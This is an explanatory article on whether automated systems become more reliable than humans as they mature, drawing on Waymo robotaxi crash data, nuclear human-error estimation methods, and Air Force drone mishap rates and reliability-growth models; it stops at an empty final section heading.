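# Whether automated systems become more reliable than humans as the technology matures

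## What is being compared

Automated systems now do much of the work that people once did by hand in aircraft, factories and trains, and since 2020 they have carried the public in taxis with no driver. People have long asked whether such systems fail less often than humans doing the same work, and whether they improve relative to humans as the technology matures, meaning as experience accumulates and engineers correct defects. Reliability can be measured in several ways, and the results may not agree.

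For example, the driverless taxi company Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents this figure alongside the news that California had just barred the same cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". Both judgments can be right. Waymo's figures count crashes and, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, come from city streets. The state acted because cars had driven into freeway construction zones, though they hit nothing there.

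### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the broader term. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Autopilots and elevators without attendants both qualify.

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, held that a system bound by rules that permit no deviation is automated but not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action", as quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) instead defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve its goals without external control, and distinguishes it from artificial intelligence.

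A robotaxi passes the Board's test more easily than NASA's, because remote staff help cars that get stuck. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars are "highly automated" and not autonomous, since people still work behind the scenes. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

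How engineers can test a machine's reliability depends on whether it follows a fixed procedure. If it does, they can in principle try every input. IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, notes that a machine that produces new responses to new circumstances needs other methods of verification.

### Reliability, failure and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time or distance under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the definition. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance.

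A failure occurs when a system stops delivering the service it should, and a fault is the defect that causes it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes both from an error, which is an incorrect internal state of the system. A fault is dormant until circumstances activate it. It then produces an error, which becomes a failure only if it reaches the service that the user receives. Software can therefore run for years with a serious fault in it, so a record without failures is weaker evidence of a sound design than it seems.

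The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of opportunity to fail, such as miles driven or flights completed. Failure counts are misleading without exposure. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, yet the crash rate per million miles is falling. Sometimes the rate can't be calculated, because American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 50 crashes serious enough for a police report involving cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, but without mileage the researchers could not tell whether that was many or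 few.

The same rule for counting failures also needs to apply to humans and automated systems. Until 2025, a company had to log a crash when its driverless car scraped its undercarriage entering a parking lot, but few human drivers would report a scrape like that.

If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, failure rate and reliability can each be calculated from the other. With a rate of λ failures per mile, the probability of covering *d* miles without a failure is e^(−λ*d*). At one failure per million miles, a system has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 miles without failing, but a 37% chance of completing a million. A maturing system's failure rate changes over time, so an average over its whole history can misstate how it performs now.

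Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe or safe without being reliable. Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they sent spurious signals, as expected. The software interpreted these signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The craft crashed even though the legs and software both met their requirements. In Leveson's terms, no component failed; the designers had overlooked an interaction between components. Avižienis and colleagues would still record a failure of the whole system, because their definition of failure includes cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This disagreement affects how a driverless car is judged. If the car follows its program faithfully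 into a construction zone, it has a perfect record when measured against the program, but a poor one when measured against what a road user needs from it.

The reverse case is a system that often stops but harms nobody. SAE International describes a driverless car that halts because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car is less reliable because it couldn't complete its trip unaided, but stopping may have been safe. Designers sometimes have to trade reliability for safety, or safety for reliability. Leveson points out that a stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but if it works at a higher pressure, a rupture does more damage.

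### Levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how driving is divided between the person and the system, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system can drive everywhere a person reasonably could). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, supervises the system and handles whatever it misses. Ford's BlueCruise, which the public can buy, is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe stop without anyone having to step in. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

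A Level 4 system does this only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because a fixed course behind barriers is an easy domain. The level describes what the manufacturer intends the system to do, and a higher level doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. Driving a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder task than running a Level 4 shuttle on an enclosed track.

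### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between the machine alone and the human alone, at the same task and in the same conditions. IIHS came close to this by comparing Waymo's driverless miles with miles people drove in the same cities over the same years. Waymo's cars were not entirely alone, though, because they had remote human assistants.

Another comparison is between a human with a machine and a human without one. This is the relevant test for Level 2 cars and for airliners, where pilots and automation share the work. The pair's failure rate can't be inferred from the machine's alone. According to IIHS, the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system can make drivers less attentive, and many drivers trust the system too much. A better system could in principle make the driver less watchful.

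The comparison that causes the most confusion is between a machine operating in conditions chosen for it and humans driving in all conditions. People drive in snow, on unlit country roads and late at night after a party, while the machine's operator can choose not to run it in those situations. The comparison can also be biased against the machine. Highways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a robotaxi that stays in the city looks worse than it should when compared with an average that includes highway driving. Matching by city does not remove the problem. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that the two groups drove on different mixes of streets.

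The answers can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 8 on busy roads. They drive equal distances on each, so their overall rate is 5. Suppose also that an automated car works only on the quiet streets.

| Who drives | Where | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All roads | 5 |
| People alone | Quiet streets | 2 |
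| Machine alone | Quiet streets | 3 |
| Person supervising the machine | Quiet streets | 1.5 |

The machine is the same in every row. It has 40% fewer crashes than people in general but 50% more than people on the streets where it drives, so replacing those drivers would add crashes. With an alert supervisor behind the wheel, the pair has 25% fewer crashes than an unaided driver. The pair loses that advantage if the supervisor's attention drifts and its crash rate rises to 2.5.

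### Three meanings of "mature"

Maturity can mean the number of years since a technology appeared. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so at the end of 2026 it is seventeen or six years old, depending on which date is used.

Maturity looks different when measured by accumulated use rather than age. IIHS put Waymo's driverless distance from 2021 to 2024 at about 50 million miles. By June 2026 the total was 271 million, and Clubic reports that the last 50 million came after the update at the end of March, so one quarter added about as much driverless distance as those four years. Miles driven matter more than a system's age for finding rare faults, but only if they are driven in the conditions at issue. Waymo had wanted to drive on freeways since 2009 but offered the public driverless freeway rides only from November 2025.

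Maturity can also mean the number of successive designs, each with the known faults of its predecessor removed. This measure can conflict with accumulated use, because the newest generation of an old product may have hardly been used. Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, Reimer told Sataua, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. A new version builds on lessons from earlier ones but can also bring new faults. Avižienis and colleagues therefore class every modification of a system in use as development, the phase in which faults can enter.

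### The optimistic and the sceptical claim

The optimistic claim is that machines improve while people stay much the same. A driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving, and new beginners start from nothing every year. When engineers find a fault in a fleet, they can correct it in every car, and the correction stays. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because they failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Human drivers also "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", in the words of the IIHS president David Harkey, whereas software does not drink or fall asleep. On this view, enough use and correction is all it takes for the machine's failure rate to fall below the human rate and keep falling.

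Sceptics answer that developers fix the easily found faults first, leaving those that occur in situations too rare for anyone to have met and corrected. Expanding into new settings also introduces new faults. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and the construction-zone incursions of November 2026 came after the company had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Machines also fail in ways that people do not. Leveson argues that accidents in which every part works as specified, like the Mars Polar Lander's, become more common as designs grow more complex, and that engineers can no longer test such systems thoroughly before use. Sceptics also argue that the worst failures are so infrequent that a record long enough to establish their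 rate may not exist. Clubic reports that after 271 million miles, Waymo still had too few fatal crashes to isolate them in its statistics.

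## How reliable people are

Comparing automated systems with people requires a human failure rate, and there are two main ways to get one. Nuclear engineers break a task into steps and estimate the chance of a mistake at each step. Road safety agencies count crashes and divide by miles driven.

### Estimating errors task by task

A human error probability is the number of errors people make at a task divided by the number of times they attempt it. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US nuclear regulator, puts ordinary performance at between one error in 100 attempts and one in 1,000. Exceptional performance reaches one in 10,000 or better, and poor performance can be one in 10 or worse. Typical hardware is much more reliable than that.

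The best-known way to estimate these probabilities is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories. An analyst lists the steps of a task, looks up a base error probability for each, adjusts it for the working conditions, and allows for the chance that someone catches the mistake. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through the response to a small leak of reactor coolant. One step is to read the coolant pressure from a chart recorder, which plots the value as a line on paper.

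The base probability of misreading a chart recorder is 0.006. Bell and Swain assume moderately high stress, which doubles the error probability for simple actions such as turning a switch and multiplies it by five for tasks that involve monitoring or doing several things at once. The chance of a misreading therefore rises to 0.03. A second operator is in the room but is busy on the telephone and mostly relies on the first. Under THERP, the chance that someone this dependent on the first operator misses the error is (1 + 0.03)/2, or 0.515. The probability of an uncorrected misreading is then 0.03 × 0.515, or about 0.015 (one in 65).

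The same procedure also includes reading a temperature from a digital display and a point from a printed graph. The rows of this table differ only in the display.

| What the operator reads | Base probability | Under stress (×5) | Second operator misses it | Uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital readout | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.0025 |
| Chart recorder | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.515 | 0.015 |
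| Graph | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.026 |

The operators have an 8.2% chance of failing across the nine critical steps in the control room. Bell and Swain then add an alarm that sounds if the operators overlook a falling water level in a tank. They estimate a 5% chance that the operators miss this alarm when ten alarms sound at once. The alarm lowers the overall failure probability only to 7.3%, because most of the risk comes from misread displays.

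Time pressure can increase the probability of error more than stress does. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, re-examined the multipliers in another method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). A shortage of time multiplies the probability of error by up to 11, inconsistent meanings in displays or procedures by up to 3, and high emotional stress by up to 2.

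These numbers are less certain than they look. Bell and Williams went through some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 with usable error data. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of THERP's base figures are extrapolated from similar work outside nuclear plants, and that its uncertainty ranges are based on judgment. The range for the chart recorder runs from 0.002 to 0.018. THERP and HEART can also give different estimates for the same job. In *Human Error Probability Estimation for Process Risk Assessment*, Nespoli and Ditali used both to estimate how often control-room staff would fail to stop an accident at a chemical tank. With 10 minutes before the critical alarm and 20 after it, THERP gave about 0.001 and HEART about 0.01. Nespoli and Ditali describe the results as in substantial agreement, but a tenfold gap is large when judging whether a machine would do better. The methods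 are more useful for comparing control-room designs than for setting a human benchmark.

### Crashes per mile

Driving accidents are common enough to count. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is one death for every 91 million miles. The rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.99, but the first quarter usually has the lowest rate of the year. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that keeps its own count, estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026.

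Less serious crashes are far more common. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles. It puts the 2018 injury rate at 78 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's injury rates count injured people, so the rate of injury crashes is lower.

IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are not reported to police, partly because drivers fear higher insurance premiums. By those estimates, the true rate is about twice the recorded rate for all crashes and one and a half times the recorded rate for injury crashes. Deaths need no such correction, because NHTSA's final figures come from a census of fatal crashes.

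| Outcome | Recorded, per million miles | Corrected, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2025 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Injuries, 2018 | 0.78 | about 1.2 |
| All crashes | 2.1 | about 4.2 |

The injury row assumes that injuries go unreported as often as injury crashes do. Correcting for unreported crashes can change whether an automated car appears safer than people. If an automated car has 3 crashes per million miles and its operator reports every one, its crash rate is 43% higher than the recorded human rate but 29% lower than the corrected one.

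An analyst can instead leave the human crash figure unchanged and discard the machine's minor crashes. IIHS did this when it compared Waymo with human drivers. Its researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a person to have reported them. Such judgments can be wrong, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have, uses two definitions of a police-reportable crash to give a low and a high estimate. Raising the human figure and also discarding the machine's minor crashes would correct twice for the crashes people don't report, making the machine look safer than it is.

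The figure of 2.1 counts each crash once, however many vehicles were in it, whereas a robotaxi company's record includes every crash involving one of its cars. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, so the human rate per vehicle is higher than 2.1. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists further mismatches in vehicle age, driving environment and the definition of severity. Death rates also vary widely by state. NHTSA's estimates for early 2026 range from 0.38 deaths per 100 million miles in Alaska, where only five people died, to 1.60 in Mississippi.

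### Which human is the standard

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or newly licensed, and they account for more than their share of the harm. About 30% of US road deaths occur in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 or older. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* reports that young and impaired drivers are also over-represented in fatal crashes that involve speeding.

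Tiredness is harder to measure, because no breath test detects it. Bell and Williams estimate that people are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m., and that each 24 hours of lost sleep adds about 20%. Those figures cover many kinds of work and understate the danger on the road, because a driver who falls asleep stops controlling the car.

Whether an automated car is safer than a human driver can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles. By a rough calculation, excluding those miles and the 30% of deaths that involve drunk drivers lowers the death rate from 1.10 to about 0.79 per 100 million miles. An automated car with a rate of 0.95 would then be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober driver.

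Which figure to use depends on the decision. A government that wants fewer deaths should compare the machine with the people who would otherwise have driven those miles, including drunk drivers. Someone who would have driven home sober gains nothing from a car that is only safer than the average driver. For a robotaxi passenger, the alternative is often a professional driver, who has more practice but may work late at night on busy streets. Practice makes a large difference in the nuclear industry's models. In SPAR-H, a simplified form of THERP that Kelly and Boring teach, an inexperienced operator is 20 times as likely to misdiagnose a problem as a highly experienced one.

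Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall as a result. This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, since a careful and competent driver is not drunk or drowsy. It is also harder to apply, because police do not record crashes by how careful the driver usually is. Regulators therefore have no ready-made crash rate for this group and must estimate one or judge how the vehicle drives case by case.

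### The 94% claim

Advocates of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a statistical brief that NHTSA published in 2015, based on a survey from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and assigned each a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of cases and to the vehicle and the surroundings in about 2% each. NHTSA cautioned in the brief that the critical reason is not intended to be read as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault.

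The last failure is usually the driver's because the driver controls the car. If a driver turns across traffic because a junction is confusingly marked, the critical reason is the turn, even though better markings might have prevented it. If every car were automated, the same method would assign most crashes to the automation.

Removing the driver would also leave in place the errors that designers and maintenance crews made earlier, since automated systems have designers and maintenance crews too. Kelly and Boring distinguish active errors, which trigger an accident, from latent errors, which lie unnoticed in a system beforehand. In a review of 37 incidents at nuclear plants, latent errors were several times as common as active ones. There were 19 design deficiencies and 17 cases of inadequate maintenance, compared with 7 incorrect actions by operators during the incidents.

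How many crashes automation prevents also depends on which human errors it avoids. In 2020 Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, re-examined crashes from the NHTSA survey. They estimated that cars which always saw the hazard and were never incapacitated would prevent only about a third of them. Many of the rest involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions. An automated car could avoid those crashes too, but only if its designers put safety ahead of speed. The 94% figure is the share of crashes in which a person made the last mistake, and it doesn't measure how often a machine would fail in that person's place.

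### The failures that people catch

Accident statistics leave out the accidents that people prevented. Kelly and Boring point out that people make errors constantly but that most have no consequences, often because the person notices and corrects them. People also catch equipment failures. In Nespoli and Ditali's analysis of a chemical tank, a valve opens by itself and a pressure control then fails. Using THERP, they estimate that staff with half an hour to act prevent the accident about 999 times in 1,000. An accident investigator would see only the remaining case and record a human error. These modelled figures depend heavily on time. With 15 minutes, the staff fail about one time in 20, and with less than a minute they always fail.

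Accident records leave out the crashes that drivers prevent, for example by braking when another car runs a red light. This is a good reason to distrust any argument based on the share of accidents that people cause, since a machine that replaces a driver must also prevent the crashes that the driver would have prevented. Comparisons of crashes per mile are less affected, because the human rate of 2.1 and the machine's rate already reflect the crashes that each avoided. Some distortion remains, because human drivers who swerve around a robotaxi that is driving badly improve its record.

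### Whether people have improved

Human performance can improve, although the optimistic claim about automation assumes that it stays the same. American roads have become much safer per mile over the long run, and the 2025 death rate was the second lowest since records began in 1975, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The lowest was 1.08 per 100 million miles in 2014. The rate then rose to 1.38 in 2021, with a sharp increase during the pandemic, and has fallen every year since 2022. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* concludes that the rate has not improved since 2014, which is true of the end points but leaves out a 20% fall in the four years to 2025.

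The death rate on the roads can fall without drivers making fewer mistakes. Airbags help people survive crashes, while electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking can prevent a crash after the driver makes a mistake. Training and experience reduce errors in the nuclear models, but Bell and Williams cite evidence that experience does not broadly protect people from the effects of ageing on basic mental functions. They also found no reason to change 32 of HEART's 38 original multipliers after 30 years of further research, although there was no new evidence for some of these. Much of the improvement on the roads has therefore probably come from equipment, some of it automated. As more cars brake for their drivers, the human benchmark increasingly reflects the performance of a person and a machine together, and a driverless car has to beat a lower crash rate.

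## How reliability grows with use

Drivers' records have improved largely because their equipment has. Each time an automated system fails, someone works out why, engineers correct the design or the procedure, and the corrected version goes back into use. The resulting fall in failure rate is called reliability growth. It is often fast at first and then slows, because the faults that cause the most failures are also the easiest to find.

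### Learning from a single failure

The US Air Force follows this cycle when it loses a drone. Stanley's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* describes how investigators look for the cause and pass their results to a safety board of pilots, maintainers and outside specialists. The board recommends changes, which have included new training, upgraded equipment and different flight procedures.

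A fleet improves faster than a person because all its machines share a design. Suppose a software fault makes a driverless car fail once every 10 million miles. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year will fail this way about five times a year, and after the first failure engineers can correct every car. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 770 years to cover 10 million miles. People do learn from each other's accidents, through driving lessons or the reports that airlines circulate, but each person has to learn separately and may forget. The drawback of a shared design is that all thousand cars have the fault until engineers fix it.

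The cycle can break down even when the weakness is known and the part is replaced on a schedule. The Air Force lost an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, in the Mediterranean after its propeller fell off. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that investigators focused on a retaining ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure". The ring was about halfway to the 3,000 flight hours at which maintainers would have replaced it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* adds that investigators found no sign of a defective part and that the ring may have worn out early.

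### The power law

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failure records of several kinds of equipment against their operating time. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to straight lines, which means that they followed a power law:

cumulative failure rate = k × T^(−a)

Here T is the total operating time so far, k sets the starting level, and a measures how fast the rate falls. Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later put the rule into statistical form, so engineers call it the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model.

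The cumulative rate, k × T^(−a), is all failures so far divided by all operating time so far, T. When a system is improving, the cumulative rate is higher than the current rate because it includes the early years, when failures were more frequent. Multiplying the cumulative rate by T gives the total number of failures, k × T^(1−a). The current rate is the slope of that total, (1 − a) × k × T^(−a), which is (1 − a) times the cumulative rate.

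The Reaper provides a worked example. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, tracked its Class A mishaps, the Air Force's most serious category. At the time, a mishap was Class A if it destroyed an aircraft, killed or permanently disabled someone, or cost at least $2 million. Losses to enemy fire do not count. The cumulative rate was 11.5 per 100,000 flight hours when the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and 3.5 when it had flown 1.14 million. Those two points give

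a = ln(11.5 / 3.5) / ln(11.4) ≈ 0.49

Extending the same curve to 2.67 million hours gives a cumulative rate of about 2.31, compared with the 2.32 the Air Force recorded. The formula gives a current rate at that point of about 1.2 (0.51 × 2.31). With *a* = 0.49, the fleet has to fly about four times as many hours to halve its failure rate.

The close match is partly luck. The fleet had about 40 serious mishaps in its first 1.14 million hours and about 62 by 2.67 million, so the prediction covered only 22 new ones. There could easily have been four or five more or fewer by chance, which would have moved the result by almost 0.2.

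A cumulative rate also does not show when the improvement happened. Jaussi and Hoffmann's yearly figures and the later total are enough to calculate the rate for each period.

| Period | Flight hours | Class A mishaps | Per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| To fiscal 2009 | 52,000 | 10 | 19.1 |
| Fiscal 2010–2013 | 416,000 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Fiscal 2014–2017 | 910,000 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Next 1.29 million hours | 1,290,000 | about 19 | 1.5 |

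The mishap rate fell by almost 90% after the first 52,000 hours and then stayed level for eight years. The cumulative rate still fell in each of those years except fiscal 2015, when there were 10 mishaps, because the early losses had made it higher than the new annual rates. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) correctly reported that drone mishap rates had dropped sharply and levelled out. If the rate had stayed at that level, the cumulative rate at 2.67 million hours would have been about 2.8. It was 2.32, which is evidence of a second, smaller improvement. The power law therefore predicted the total well but did not predict that the rate would fall in steps.

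### Drones and crewed aircraft at equal flight hours

A new system usually looks less reliable than an old one when the two are compared at the same date. Jaussi and Hoffmann quote a 2008 comparison by Tvaryanas and Thompson, who found that in the five years to 2005 the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, per 100,000 flight hours, against 1.6 for the A-10, a crewed attack aircraft. Over those years the Predator fleet's total flying time grew from about 17,000 hours to 141,000, while the A-10 fleet's passed 4 million. When the A-10 fleet had flown 100,000 hours in total, its rate of serious mishaps was 12.6 per 100,000 hours. The comparison by date therefore confused the reliability of each aircraft with the Air Force's experience of flying it.

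Jaussi and Hoffmann instead compared aircraft after equal amounts of flying. This table gives cumulative Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Reaper, three older crewed aircraft and the F-22, a much newer fighter.

| Fleet flight hours | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | not reached |
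| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | not reached |

At 1.14 million hours, these rates amount to about 40 serious mishaps for the Reaper, 44 each for the F-15 and A-10, and 77 for the F-16. Chance could easily explain the Reaper's difference of four from the F-15 and A-10, but not its difference of 37 from the F-16. At 225,000 hours, the Reaper had had 14 serious mishaps and the F-22 had had 13. Using a chi-square test, Jaussi and Hoffmann also found a significant difference only for the F-16. That test is meant for separate counts, but they applied it to cumulative rates, each of which includes the earlier ones. They acknowledge that this use is unusual and offer the results as description, so the raw counts are better evidence.

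The F-16, F-15 and A-10 all reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, and the Reaper's designers could draw on what engineers learned afterwards, so a drone that matches those fighters is not necessarily good by the standards of 2015. The F-22 is a fairer comparison in this respect, because it passed 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, a year after the Reaper did. At that point its cumulative accident rate was little more than half the Reaper's, although the gap had nearly closed by 225,000 hours. The missions also differ, since a Reaper spends much of its time circling on surveillance, while fighters train for combat at high speed. The cost threshold also counts against expensive aircraft, because the same dent costs more to repair on an F-22.

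Comparisons by flight hours can also mislead when another operator has already flown the aircraft, because the newer operator's hours understate how mature the design is. The A-7, another attack aircraft, showed no early fall in its Air Force mishap rate, which was 6.6 at 100,000 hours and 6.7 at 1.14 million. Jaussi and Hoffmann think part of the reason is probably that the US Navy had been flying the A-7 since 1965, three years before the Air Force began. If so, the Navy had already encountered many of the early faults.

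Whether a technology is maturing as earlier ones did is best judged by comparing them at equal flight hours. A commander choosing an aircraft today needs current accident rates, even if they are based on little experience. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives these figures for fiscal 2023. That year, the damage threshold for Class A accidents was $2.5 million. Class B covered damage from $600,000 up to that amount, as well as injuries less severe than those in Class A.

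| Mishaps per 100,000 hours, fiscal 2023 | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.18 | 2.91 |
| Class B | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Both | 3.13 | 3.14 |

Drones had about two and a half times as many of the worst mishaps as crewed aircraft, but the total number of mishaps was almost identical. Pilots on board may be saving damaged aircraft that a remote crew would lose. The Air Force may also accept more risk with drones because they are cheaper to replace and carry no crew. One year of data is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

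The 2023 drone accident rate was the highest since fiscal 2016, so the improvement had partly reversed. The drones' design may not be the cause, because crewed aircraft also had a high accident rate that year. Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate of severe accidents across the US military was 55% higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier. The Air Force was short of experienced maintainers in 2023, and such a shortage can make aircraft less reliable even when their design hasn't changed.

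### People still fly the Reaper

A pilot and a sensor operator control the Reaper from the ground over a data link, so its record is evidence about how a new technology matures, not about what happens when a machine replaces human judgement. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite a study by Giese, Carr and Chahl, which found that 42% of 52 serious Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2004 to 2012 involved human error.

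A crash in Nevada in June 2016 involved both the automation and the pilot. A crew took over a Reaper drone flying at 8,500 feet without realising that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When they engaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took this for a malfunction and used a command that switched off both the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. He then returned to a checklist and missed the stall warnings, and the aircraft spun into the ground. A pilot on board might have felt the aircraft slowing down.

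It is also unclear how much of the Reaper's improvement came from the machine. An Air Force safety engineer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* credits "design and system re-engineering" for the falling drone mishap rates. In 2018, Air Force Times instead pointed to operators' greater practice. Both probably contributed, but mishap rates alone don't show how much each did. A fully automated aircraft would benefit only from corrections to the machine and its maintenance.

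### A worst-case bound

Reliability improves more slowly after the early gains. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* reports that the Air Force had 44 serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in 1947, fewer than 10 in 1959 and fewer than 2 in 1983. After that, the rate was hard to reduce because "all obvious, easy fixes have been made".

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996), worked out how bad the remaining faults can be. They assume that a system starts with N faults, that engineers correct each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, and that the system's use does not change. Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it has caused no failure by time T, and so is still there, is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is therefore

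λ × e^(−λT)

A fault with a high λ will almost certainly be gone by then, while one with a low λ will probably remain but rarely cause trouble. Faults with a λ in between do the most harm, as this table shows for a system that has driven 1 million miles.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance it remains | Expected failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000 miles | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
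| Every 1 million miles | 37% | 0.37 |
| Every 10 million miles | 90% | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative of λ × e^(−λT) to zero shows that the contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so N faults together cannot contribute more than

N / (e × T)

For example, if a car's software starts with 100 faults and the fleet drives 50 million miles, the expected failure rate is at most 100 / (2.718 × 50 million), or 0.74 failures per million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 3.3 billion miles to lower that bound to one failure per 91 million miles, the rate of deaths on American roads. Most software failures would not kill anyone, so this is a much stricter target than matching human drivers' death rate.

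The real rate will usually be well below the bound, because the bound assumes that every fault has the most harmful possible λ for that exact mileage. The weak point is N, the number of faults in the program, which nobody knows. Engineers have to estimate it from the program's size and experience with similar programs, and doubling N doubles the bound. The bound also fails if corrections introduce new faults or the fleet moves to different roads.

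Under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions, doubling the exposure halves the bound. The Reaper's rate fell more slowly, taking about four times the exposure to halve on the fitted power law. A likely reason is that many of the Reaper's failures came from worn parts and crew errors, which do not disappear after happening once. The bound suits software better than aircraft because software does not wear out.

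### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

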